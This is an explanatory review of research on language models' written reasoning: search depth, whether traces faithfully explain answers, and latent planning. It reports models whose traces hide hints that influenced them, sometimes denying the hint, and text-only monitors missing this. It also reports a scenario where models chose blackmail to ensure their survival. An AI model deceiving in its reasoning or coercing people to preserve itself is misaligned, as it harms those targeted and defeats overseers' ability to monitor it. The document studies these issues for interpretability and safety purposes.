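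Training can also make a model search more widely or more narrowly. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers in the Game of 24, its attempts became more varied, but a larger model they trained on mathematics began to make more similar attempts and got more of them right. Breadth therefore seems useful when a task offers many possibilities and few clues about which will work, as four-in-a-row often does for an inexperienced player.

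The shape of a trace can also help predict whether the answer is right. *Playing Psychic* (2026) extracted trees from traces about coding problems and used features such as depth, size and branching to predict accuracy. But models with different trees can be equally accurate. Zeng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta had similar accuracy, although DeepSeek-R1 explored more alternatives and a larger share of Grok's attempts succeeded.

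There is little evidence on the newest models, partly because their developers rarely release full traces. According to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), OpenAI's Astra writes much narrower trees than other models on mathematics problems, with far fewer steps but about the same depth. A capable model evidently doesn't need a broad written search for every task, and the link between breadth and winning among the tournament's models may not hold for newer models.

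### Is the comparison with people fair?

Chen and colleagues also conclude that models search less deeply than people. They set the models' average of 1.78 plies against the four to six that van Opheusden and colleagues estimated for human players, and acknowledge that the two figures come from different procedures. There are other differences too:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the estimate | Inferred from their moves | Read from their traces |
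| What "depth" means | Length of the line rated best | Length of the longest line written |
| Experience of the game | Some practice | The rules only |
| How they see the board | As a grid of pieces | As a line of text |
| Result | 4 to 6 plies | 1.00 to 3.48 plies, by model |

Some of these differences exaggerate the gap. The human estimate is probably too high, partly because it counts moves that people hold only vaguely in mind, while the estimate for models includes only moves with a definite square. One difference makes the gap look smaller, since the longest line in a tree is at least as long as the line a player prefers. Nobody knows how large the gap would be if researchers measured both groups the same way.

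Researchers could ask people to think aloud while playing and give the transcripts to the same judge. They could also infer how deeply the models search from their moves alone, as van Opheusden and colleagues did for people. Chen and colleagues adapted the program from the human study, but they gave it the trees from the traces, so it doesn't give a separate estimate of depth.

Practice matters at least as much as the method of measurement. People playing an unfamiliar game for the first time seem mostly not to look past their own move. The models were in a similar position, because each turn began with the rules and the current board, and nothing they learned in one game carried over to the next. They may have read about similar games in training, but beginners are probably still a better comparison than people who have played dozens of games. Compared with beginners, the models' average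 of 1.78 plies doesn't look especially shallow.

The models also had to work out the position from a string of letters and numbers, whereas a person can see at a glance that three pieces form a diagonal. The models' traces contained far more coordinates than moves considered, which suggests that they spent much of their writing on working out the position.

Finally, GPT-5 and the other closed models played in the tournament, but Chen and colleagues could not include them in the regression without full traces. The results therefore don't show how deeply those models searched or whether they won through deep lookahead.

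None of these objections changes the description of the 14 models' traces. The models usually listed several candidate moves and rarely followed one beyond the opponent's first reply, and those that listed more candidates tended to win more. The gap is large enough that practised people plausibly look further ahead than these models write, but the study does not establish that models are worse at looking ahead than people with the same experience. It also included no games between people and models, so it provides no direct evidence of which play better.

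### Comparing words with words

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared people and models more directly, though not with a game, in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. Their full collection has 192,212 traces from 18 models. For the comparison with people, they wrote 30 problems that need no specialist knowledge, such as working out why a friend is slow to answer messages. People thought aloud while solving them, producing 1,346 transcripts, and 15 models solved the same problems. GPT-4.1 then marked where each transcript or trace showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts or returning to an earlier step after a mistake.

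After adjusting for length, Li and colleagues found 25 of the 28 elements more often in the models' traces than in people's transcripts. These included backtracking and working backwards from the goal, both useful in a search. An earlier version of the study had only 54 human transcripts, and The Decoder's article about it, *New study maps how AI models think*, described working backwards as far more common in people. The larger sample is better evidence, but the reversal shows how much such comparisons can depend on which people and problems the researchers choose.

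Li and colleagues warn that the transcripts may understate how much people reason, because think-aloud records are incomplete. None of the 28 elements measures how far ahead someone looks, so the study cannot show whether people search more deeply than models.

It did find that people's transcripts were much less coherent when they reached a wrong answer than when they reached a right one. In the models' traces, the difference was less than a quarter as large. A reader can often tell from a person's words that their reasoning has broken down, but a model's trace may still seem coherent when its answer is wrong.

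## Is a model's written reasoning a reliable guide to its decisions?

Chen and colleagues also used the search trees from the traces to predict which moves the models would play in four-in-a-row. A myopic rule, which looks only at the position directly after each candidate move, predicted the moves better than minimax did. This casts doubt on whether the long lines of play in a trace guide the choice. The same doubt applies to reasoning traces in general. Careful reading can show whether a trace is plausible, but not whether it led to the answer. Researchers therefore change something in the question, the trace or the model's activations, and see what happens to the answer.

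### Planting a hint

Experimenters can ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model picks B much more often with the hint, the hint influenced it. The experimenters then read the reasoning traces that ended in B. A trace that argues for B on the facts and never mentions the professor has left out a cause of the answer.

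Miles Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which had no extra training in reasoning. As one cue, they made (A) the correct option in every worked example in the prompt. The models then chose (A) more often and wrote plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

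Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. For many combinations of model and hint, the rate was below 20%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate levelled off far below 100%. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models even wrote that they saw no hint, although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers.

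What an omission proves is less clear. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An experiment by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues in *Thought Branches* (2025) gives that view some support. They found 40 questions on which a hint made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model noticeably more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of that trace into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had the model finish each version 100 times.

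The wrong answer became more common, usually gradually, as Macar and colleagues copied more of the trace, so the hint worked at least partly through the text. The model also wrote "Wait", which often signals rechecking, 30% less frequently when given a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to recheck a step, and the resulting text leads to the answer.

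A trace that doesn't mention a hint is therefore incomplete, but the written reasoning may still help the model reach its answer. A reader could follow the steps to that answer without learning why the model took them. The 25% figure measures how often models mention a planted hint when the experimenters already know that it influenced the answer, so it does not mean that three-quarters of ordinary traces are unfaithful.

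### Cutting the trace short

Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the trace itself in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They stopped a model partway through its reasoning and made it answer immediately. If a model always gives the same answer after a fifth of the trace as after all of it, it didn't need the rest to reach that answer. They also inserted mistakes, paraphrased the text and replaced it with meaningless filler. These changes altered some answers but not others, and larger models' answers tended to depend less on the written reasoning.

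Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned such interventions into scores. Their measure of whether a trace is necessary compares p, the probability of the model's answer given its trace, with p₀, the probability of the same answer when the model may not write a trace:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\log p - \log p_0}{-(\log p + \log p_0)}$$

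If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with the trace and 0.25 without it, the score is 0.86. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the score is zero and the trace was unnecessary. Two similar scores detect other problems. If paraphrasing the trace makes the answer much less likely, the model may be relying on a private code in the wording. If an irrelevant trace of the same length makes the answer just as likely, the model may be using the extra tokens only for additional computation.

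Liu and colleagues tested the scores on models they had deliberately trained to have these faults. One, for example, learned to write out its working after being given the answer in the question. The scores distinguished the faults from one another, but faults that arise in ordinary training may be less clear-cut.

Forcing a model to answer early can fail to identify the most important sentence in its reasoning. One example is the problem of finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of its five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110, so the correct answer is 19. In one trace, a model started towards 20, then decided in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal and work from there, which led it to 19. A model forced to answer straight after that sentence still gets the question wrong, because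 it hasn't done the conversion yet.

### Resampling single sentences

The example comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, who devised a test that does catch it. They keep the trace up to a given sentence and let the model write the rest again 100 times. In some of these runs the model replaces the sentence with one that means something different. They compare the answers from those runs with the answers from runs that keep the original sentence:

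$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced}) \;\|\; p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of runs with the sentence and 30% of runs without it, and answers 20 in all other runs. The importance is then about 0.58.

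Sentences that set out an approach or backtracked from an earlier step mattered most. Calculations mattered less, although the forced-answer test had ranked them highest. For example, once the model decides to convert a number to decimal, it does the conversion in nearly every run, so most of the influence comes from the decision. "Planning" in this study means choosing a method, such as a formula to apply, rather than looking ahead through possible futures, so the result is not evidence that lookahead drives choices.

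The study covered 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model working on ten mathematics problems. Its method can also make an important sentence look unimportant, because the model may repeat the removed idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling until the idea did not reappear in the rest of the trace.

They applied the stricter test to a fictional scenario in which models could blackmail someone over an affair. Some traces contained lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would take as the motive. These lines were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model worked out how to apply the pressure had more effect. So a trace can influence a decision even when its most prominent reason does not.

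Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by hand or taken from another model's trace had small and unstable effects, while sentences the model could itself have written at that point had much larger effects. A model often ignores or quickly corrects text that doesn't fit what came before, so a passage may have mattered even if editing it leaves the answer unchanged.

### Reading the answer from the activations

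All these tests work on text, but a probe can look for the answer in the model's activations before the text settles on one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, answering four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly needs recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps of reasoning.

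At each point in a trace, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways. They applied the probe, which combines activations from all the text so far. They made the model answer immediately. They also gave the unfinished trace to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which acted as a monitor and either named the answer the text pointed to or replied that the text didn't settle it yet. If the probe can predict the answer when the monitor can't, the model holds information about its answer that it hasn't written down.

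On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call the text in between "performative" because it reads as if the model were still deciding. In one example, R1 had to identify what people meant by "New World Order". The probe gave more than 90% to one option before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

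On the harder questions, all three methods began close to chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between two methods as the difference in how quickly their accuracy rose over the trace, so a value of zero means that both improved at the same rate.

| | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall questions | 0.417 | 0.505 |
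| DeepSeek-R1, hard questions | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, recall questions | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard questions | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1 shows a very sharp contrast between easy and hard questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones, so difficulty doesn't remove the gap in every model. The measure also compares how fast the probe and the monitor improve, not how well they perform, so a probe that kept a small, steady lead over the monitor would score zero. On the hard questions, the probe did stay somewhat ahead. On the easy questions, the monitor may have answered later than it could have, because it was able to decline until the text was clear enough.

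Stopping the model early gives a more practical measure of how much text it needs. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. On the recall questions, this kept 97% of R1's accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On the hard questions, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy with half the tokens, which suggests that even a trace the model needs may be much longer than necessary.

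### Does backtracking show a change of mind?

A model's written reasoning would be badly misleading if it said "Wait, that's wrong" while the model's internal answer never changed. To see how often this happens, Boppana and colleagues separated R1's responses to recall questions into two groups. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about once every 50 steps in these responses, compared with about once every 22 steps in the others.

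Backtracking is therefore a rather weak sign of real uncertainty in a response as a whole. Boppana and colleagues say in their summary that it occurs "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but a difference of roughly two to one doesn't support so strong a claim.

The researchers found no reliable link between written reconsideration and jumps in the probe's reading at the level of single steps. On recall questions, R1 reconsidered about twice as often soon after a jump, which would fit the text reflecting a change that had already happened. This pattern disappeared on the hard questions, and in GPT-OSS-120B the written reconsideration seemed to come before the jump. The results also changed when the researchers altered how large a jump had to be or how many steps they searched. A reader who sees "Wait" in a trace therefore cannot conclude that the model's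 decision changed at that moment.

### Decisions readable before the first word

Some decisions can be detected even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether reasoning models would use a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather, or answer without one. They trained probes to predict this choice from activations just before the first word of reasoning. Their two main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, are much smaller than R1.

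They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen case where the model used a tool above one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests. Their accuracy dipped soon after the reasoning began and recovered by the end. Probe readings taken before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

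The probe may not have detected a decision, though. Many of the test requests came with tools that didn't fit them, so a probe that detected only whether a suitable tool was available would predict the model's behaviour well, even if the model hadn't decided anything yet.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar test on five small models that follow instructions but have no special training in reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about Iwo Jima that mentions an iPhone contains an anachronism. Before the reasoning began, a probe could predict the answer with a score above 0.9 on most tasks, though scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles about the order of objects.

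### Steering the activations

To test whether the models use the information that a probe finds, both groups steered the activations. They took the average activations before one kind of answer and subtracted the average before the other kind, which gives a direction, v. They then added a multiple of it to the model's activations, h:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A larger α means a stronger push. If v affects the decision, pushing along it should change what the model does much more than a push of similar size in an unrelated direction.

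At the strongest steering settings, Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed between 11% and 79% of tool decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of steering. Comparable steering taken from an unrelated task reversed none. In one case, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user wanted the song and the volume tool was available, so the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

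When steering made a model use a tool, its written reasoning usually included an invented supporting fact or dismissed an obvious objection. Cox and colleagues found the same pattern. In one case, a steered model's reasoning supported its answer with the false statement that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Their models also sometimes produced true premises and then an answer that contradicted them. People also explain choices with reasons that played no part in them, but results from steered models are poor evidence of how often models do this without steering.

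A further weakness of the steering experiments is that both groups kept steering the model while it wrote, so they didn't isolate its state before it began. The steering could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. One result hints at this. With reasoning switched on, the strongest steering made Qwen3-4B reverse 62% of its decisions not to use a tool on one set of requests, compared with 29% with reasoning switched off. That difference would be surprising if the written reasoning had no effect on the answer, although a longer response also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

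Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and got a different result. Early answers were harder to read on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the trace. That may be right, but Esakkiraja and colleagues left the same model out of their steering experiments because its architecture needs a different technique. They also found that its tool decisions were readable early. So the evidence that reasoning models decide in advance depends heavily on the task.

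### What an early answer does and does not prove

A chess player may like a move at first sight, check it for ten minutes and then play it. Someone who could read the player's first impression would have predicted the move correctly. The check may still have been real, because it might have uncovered a blunder, but a check that confirms the first impression looks the same as one done for show.

An early answer that a probe can read may be a settled decision or a leaning that the model would drop if the reasoning went against it. Cox and colleagues tested this in two steps. They first replaced each reasoning trace with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then replaced it with a misleading trace that implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism questions, the largest Qwen model changed 6% of its answers in the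 first test and 78% in the second.

This model could nearly always answer without its reasoning, but it usually changed its answer when the reasoning led to a different one. The misleading reasoning came from another model, so the result shows that text can override an early answer, but not how often a model's own reasoning does so.

Boppana and colleagues describe a case where R1's answer changed during its written reasoning. R1 had to say what a line of Python 3 code would print. At first the probe predicted an answer that fits Python 2, with confidence rising to 90%. Then R1 wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the probe's prediction and the answer in the text changed. Stopping R1 at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

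### When the model needs the trace

These studies mostly support the view that a trace is more informative when the model could not have answered without it. For Gemma 2 9B, written reasoning raised accuracy on the logic puzzles from 65% to 90%, and the early answer was comparatively hard for the probe to read. On the anachronism questions, reasoning raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and the probe scored 0.999.

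How hard a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues also gave the recall questions to smaller models trained to imitate R1. The probe could read the full-sized R1's answer almost immediately, but for the smallest model it began near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. One model can therefore recall an answer that another has to work out. This fits the limit on how much a network can compute before each token.

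Harder questions make a model's written reasoning more informative only if the model has no shortcut. In Anthropic's study, models acknowledged hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU questions. This need not contradict the pattern, because a hint lets the model answer a hard question without solving it. Even when the model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the trace can omit something that influenced the answer, and a monitor that reads only the text would miss it.

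### Is a game move an easy case or a hard one?

None of these studies tried to read a game move from a model's activations, so any answer for four-in-a-row is an inference. The evidence suggests that the game is closer to the hard case. It is unlikely to be common in training data, which limits how much a model can recall. GPT-OSS-120B won more games when it reasoned for longer. Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the traces and had the models choose again from what was left. When they deleted the passages about the chosen move, the model changed its move in 32% to 60% of turns, depending on the model. When they deleted only the concluding paragraphs, the move changed in at most 2.1% of turns.

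However, how much a model relies on its written reasoning probably varies a lot from position to position. If it has to block a threat, it may have chosen the move before it writes anything, as with a recall question. In an open position with many reasonable moves, it probably has to use the text to work out where the pieces are and which moves to compare. Researchers could test this by training a probe to predict the move from activations at the start of the trace, then checking whether the probe is less accurate in open positions than in forced ones.

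Even in an open position, a model might need only part of its trace. Its list of candidate moves could be essential while the long lines that follow have no effect on its choice. Similarly, R1 could lose half its text on hard science questions with little effect on its performance. A task can therefore be hard enough to require written reasoning without the model using the lookahead in that reasoning.

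## Can models plan ahead without writing the plan down?

Even if the long lines in a trace have little effect on a model's move, the model could still be looking ahead in its activations. Someone reading the trace would then underestimate how deeply the model searches. To show that a model looks ahead this way, researchers have to do more than decode its answer early.

### What would show latent planning

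Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word, and that representation must cause it to write the word (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to the later one (backward planning).

A successful probe doesn't establish either condition. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan, yet a probe could predict many of its later numbers. Suppose a model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" already represents Austin when it processes "Texas", and that removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whichever city came next.

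Some simple sentences require a model to represent a later word and use it to choose an earlier one. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the job, but the right choice depends on "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually got "a" right, but only the largest was reliable when the answer was "an". The smaller models sometimes represented the later word but didn't use it to choose the article. In a similar task, they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

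Hanna and Ameisen looked for the mechanism by breaking the activations down into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one concept. Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. The effect became much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so most of the influence passes through intermediate steps rather than going directly from the "accountant" features to "an".

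This planning spans about two words, and it is narrower than planning in a game. The model selects a goal and prepares for it, whereas a four-in-a-row player also has to compare several possible futures and account for an opponent's moves.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku planned across a whole line of verse. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

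They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated features associated with comparisons, which led to the word "like". The representation at the line break therefore met both conditions. The sound and the word also seem to be separate parts of the plan. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, when the researchers suppressed the feature for the rhyming sound, the line ended in "jaguar".

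In another test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and inserted a feature for "green", taken from a different poem. This changed the line's ending only if they did it at the line break. Across 25 poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It often rebuilt the line to fit that word. A poem that began "There once was a bot named Claude" continued with "who tried to be helpful and green".

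The 70% figure shows that the model can write towards a word chosen for it, but not how often it chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may sometimes improvise. They also report that the tools gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. The results are strong evidence that one model can plan a line of verse, but only weak evidence of how common such planning is.

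### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The model apparently improvised, combining the sound of "grab it" with the hint of compulsion in "had to".

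The same model sometimes seemed to plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element (index 1 in Python). A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. In other instances of this kind of task, the model improvised. I would treat the coding examples with some caution, because Nainani and colleagues trace this feature to the network's first layer, where very little computation has happened. Suppressing it there may have disrupted how the model processed the text so far, rather than a plan.

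In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded that this kind of planning is universal in models with a billion parameters or more. They tested 23 open models by steering them towards a new rhyme at a single token near the end of the first line. The models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. For example, without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

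Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in a line set up the rhyme. They gave the model second lines that the models had written, without the first line or the final word, and had it fill in the ending. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance.

Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test on the Qwen-3 models and found little backward planning. Steering changed the rhyme in the larger models, and the new rhyme appeared about 40% of the time. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have been more likely to end the steered line with it than the original line. It was about equally likely to do so with either line. The models seemed to write most of the second line without a plan, then retrieve the rhyme from the first line once they detected that the second was about to end.

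The tests probably account for part of the disagreement. A second line about darkness is likely to end in "night" because of its subject, so a model that only stays on topic could beat chance in Maar and colleagues' completion test. Steering changed the words before the rhyme in both studies, but those words can change without leading up to the new ending. Many models clearly retain information about a rhyme as they write a line, but the evidence that they choose earlier words to lead up to it is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen did find exceptions in the larger models, such as features for "night" that appeared before the phrase "in the night".

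### Information that models have but don't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information in a model's activations with the information the model uses. They tested 14 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models. Judged by the probes alone, planning at the line break would seem widespread.

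The researchers then ran each model on two versions of a poem, one with a first line ending in "fright" and the other in "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" version into the "fright" version. If the model uses the information at that token, its second line should now rhyme with "fear". In one successful example, the second line ended "and hoped that someone would appear".

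Copying the activations at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where doing so at the best layer produced the new rhyme in 63% of completions. It had almost no effect in the 13 other models. Copying the activations at the rhyme word worked well in most models with at least three or four billion parameters. These models apparently use information from that word directly when generating a rhyme, and make little use of the information at the line break.

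In Gemma-3-27B, the important information moved from the rhyme word to the line break about halfway through the network. Five attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of the effect at the line break.

Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems, so the 63% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%. The contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is much clearer. But the failure at the line break doesn't prove that the other models had no plan. They might form one at the rhyme word, but copying the activations there also changes the model's record of the word itself, so the experiment can't distinguish such a plan from simply looking back at that word.

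### How far does the information reach?

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's activations before it answers are related to its later outputs. They trained small models on artificial tasks and compressed the activations into a limited set of codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the code for the activations before the answer, A, and the code for the model's state at a later point, B:

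$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing A tells you nothing about B, and it rises as A becomes a better guide to B.

When the model completed sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value after ten tokens. When the model had to find a route through a network of points, the mutual information persisted. On short routes, the early activations were more informative about the second point along the way than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the destination.

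Each of these maps also contained two correct routes and a decoy. The early activations held more information about the correct route the model did not take than about the decoy. In a model trained in the usual way, the ratio between the two was 7.6 on short routes and 1.45 on longer ones. This resembles a planner keeping an alternative open. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change the activations to test whether the model used this information, which could be left over from reading the map, like the unused rhymes in Ma and Rui's models.

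### Lookahead in networks that play games

Game-playing networks that write no text provide stronger evidence of latent lookahead. Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program, but they examined only the network, which proposes a move after a single pass through its layers.

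The researchers looked at positions with one clearly best line of play. A probe could predict the third ply, the player's own next move after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. The network also used this information. Altering the activations at the square where the later move would land often harmed the choice of first move far more than altering those at most other squares. The researchers also found an attention head that carried information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Diogo Cruz (2025) reported signs that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead in some positions.

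In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found longer plans in a network that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned by trial and error, with no built-in planning program.

For each square on the board, probes could read which way the network would next push a box off it. Together, these directions formed routes for the boxes, so the plan was not limited to a fixed number of moves. The network built its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When Bush and colleagues wrote a different route into the activations, the network usually followed it. Its plans improved when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

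Neural networks can therefore learn lookahead that determines their actions. However, both of these networks were trained extensively on a single game. The Sokoban network could also run the same layers repeatedly before acting, while an ordinary language model runs its layers once per token. Neither result shows that a language model looks ahead in this way in a game whose rules it has only just read.

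### How many steps can a language model plan?

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps language models can plan before they write anything. Their task uses a star-shaped map, with a centre and several branches of equal length. For example, this map has three branches of three steps, all starting from point 7:

```
7 — 2 — 9 — 4
7 — 5 — 1 — 8
7 — 3 — 6 — 10
```

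The model receives the map only as a list of connected pairs in random order, such as "1 8, 7 3, 9 4, 5 1, 6 10, 7 2, 2 9, 7 5, 3 6". It then has to name the first point after 7 on the way to 8. The answer is 5, which you can find by working backwards from 8 to 1, then to 5, then to 7.

The possible answers are 2, 5 and 3, and nothing in their immediate surroundings tells them apart. Each connects to the centre and to one other point, and all the branches are the same length. The numbers are also reassigned at random for each map, so memorising earlier answers doesn't help. A model that guesses among the three will be right a third of the time, and with ten branches only a tenth of the time. To compare maps with different numbers of branches, k, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a score:

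$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Guessing scores zero and perfect play scores one. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

The researchers trained each model on maps of a single depth and gave it only the correct first point, with no intermediate steps, so a model got no credit for working out part of the route. They counted a depth as reached if the model did clearly better than guessing for at least one of the branch counts tested.

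| Model | How it learned the task | Deepest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Further training on the task | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen3 8B | Further training on the task | 4 steps |
| Qwen3 32B and GPT-4o | Further training on the task | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | Three examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

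Larger models handled extra branches much better than extra steps. The small transformer failed on three-step maps with ten branches. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is thousands of times larger, solved those maps perfectly but still failed at four steps. Map size doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o solved maps with ten branches of three steps (31 points) but failed on maps with two branches of six steps (13 points).

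### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

The limits in the table mainly concern what models can *discover* in training. The models first learned to name any point next to the centre, which is no better than guessing. Some then jumped to near-perfect accuracy, while others never improved. A model trained directly on six-step maps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step maps did so even on deeper maps they had never seen. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the limit, although they also report that GPT-4o managed four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine.

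The models that succeeded had therefore learned a method that could be extended. The small transformer seemed to work backwards from the target, because its attention concentrated on the points along the correct route.

The ceilings may not be very firm. At five steps, Qwen3-32B succeeded with four or five branches but failed with two, three or ten, so chance during training may have affected the results. Xu and colleagues had only 100 training examples for GPT-4o and could not train GPT-5.4 at all. They argue that more data would be unlikely to help, because performance fell so abruptly from one depth to the next. GPT-5.4's seven steps are better understood as a lower bound, and to pass at seven steps, it only had to score detectably above guessing.

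The same task became much easier when models wrote out their reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained models to list the points on the route backwards from the target before giving the answer. After about 20 training updates, all four Qwen models solved maps with twenty steps almost perfectly. The small transformer also solved many of them, but not those with ten branches.

This comparison changed both whether the models could write down intermediate results and whether their training examples showed them the method. It therefore doesn't show that a model would discover deep search by itself if it were allowed to write. In a further experiment, the researchers taught the small transformer the written method and then gradually removed the written steps. It could then plan six steps internally on maps with two branches, twice as many as it had learned to plan on its own. Some of the benefit evidently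 came from being taught the method, and that part didn't depend on writing.

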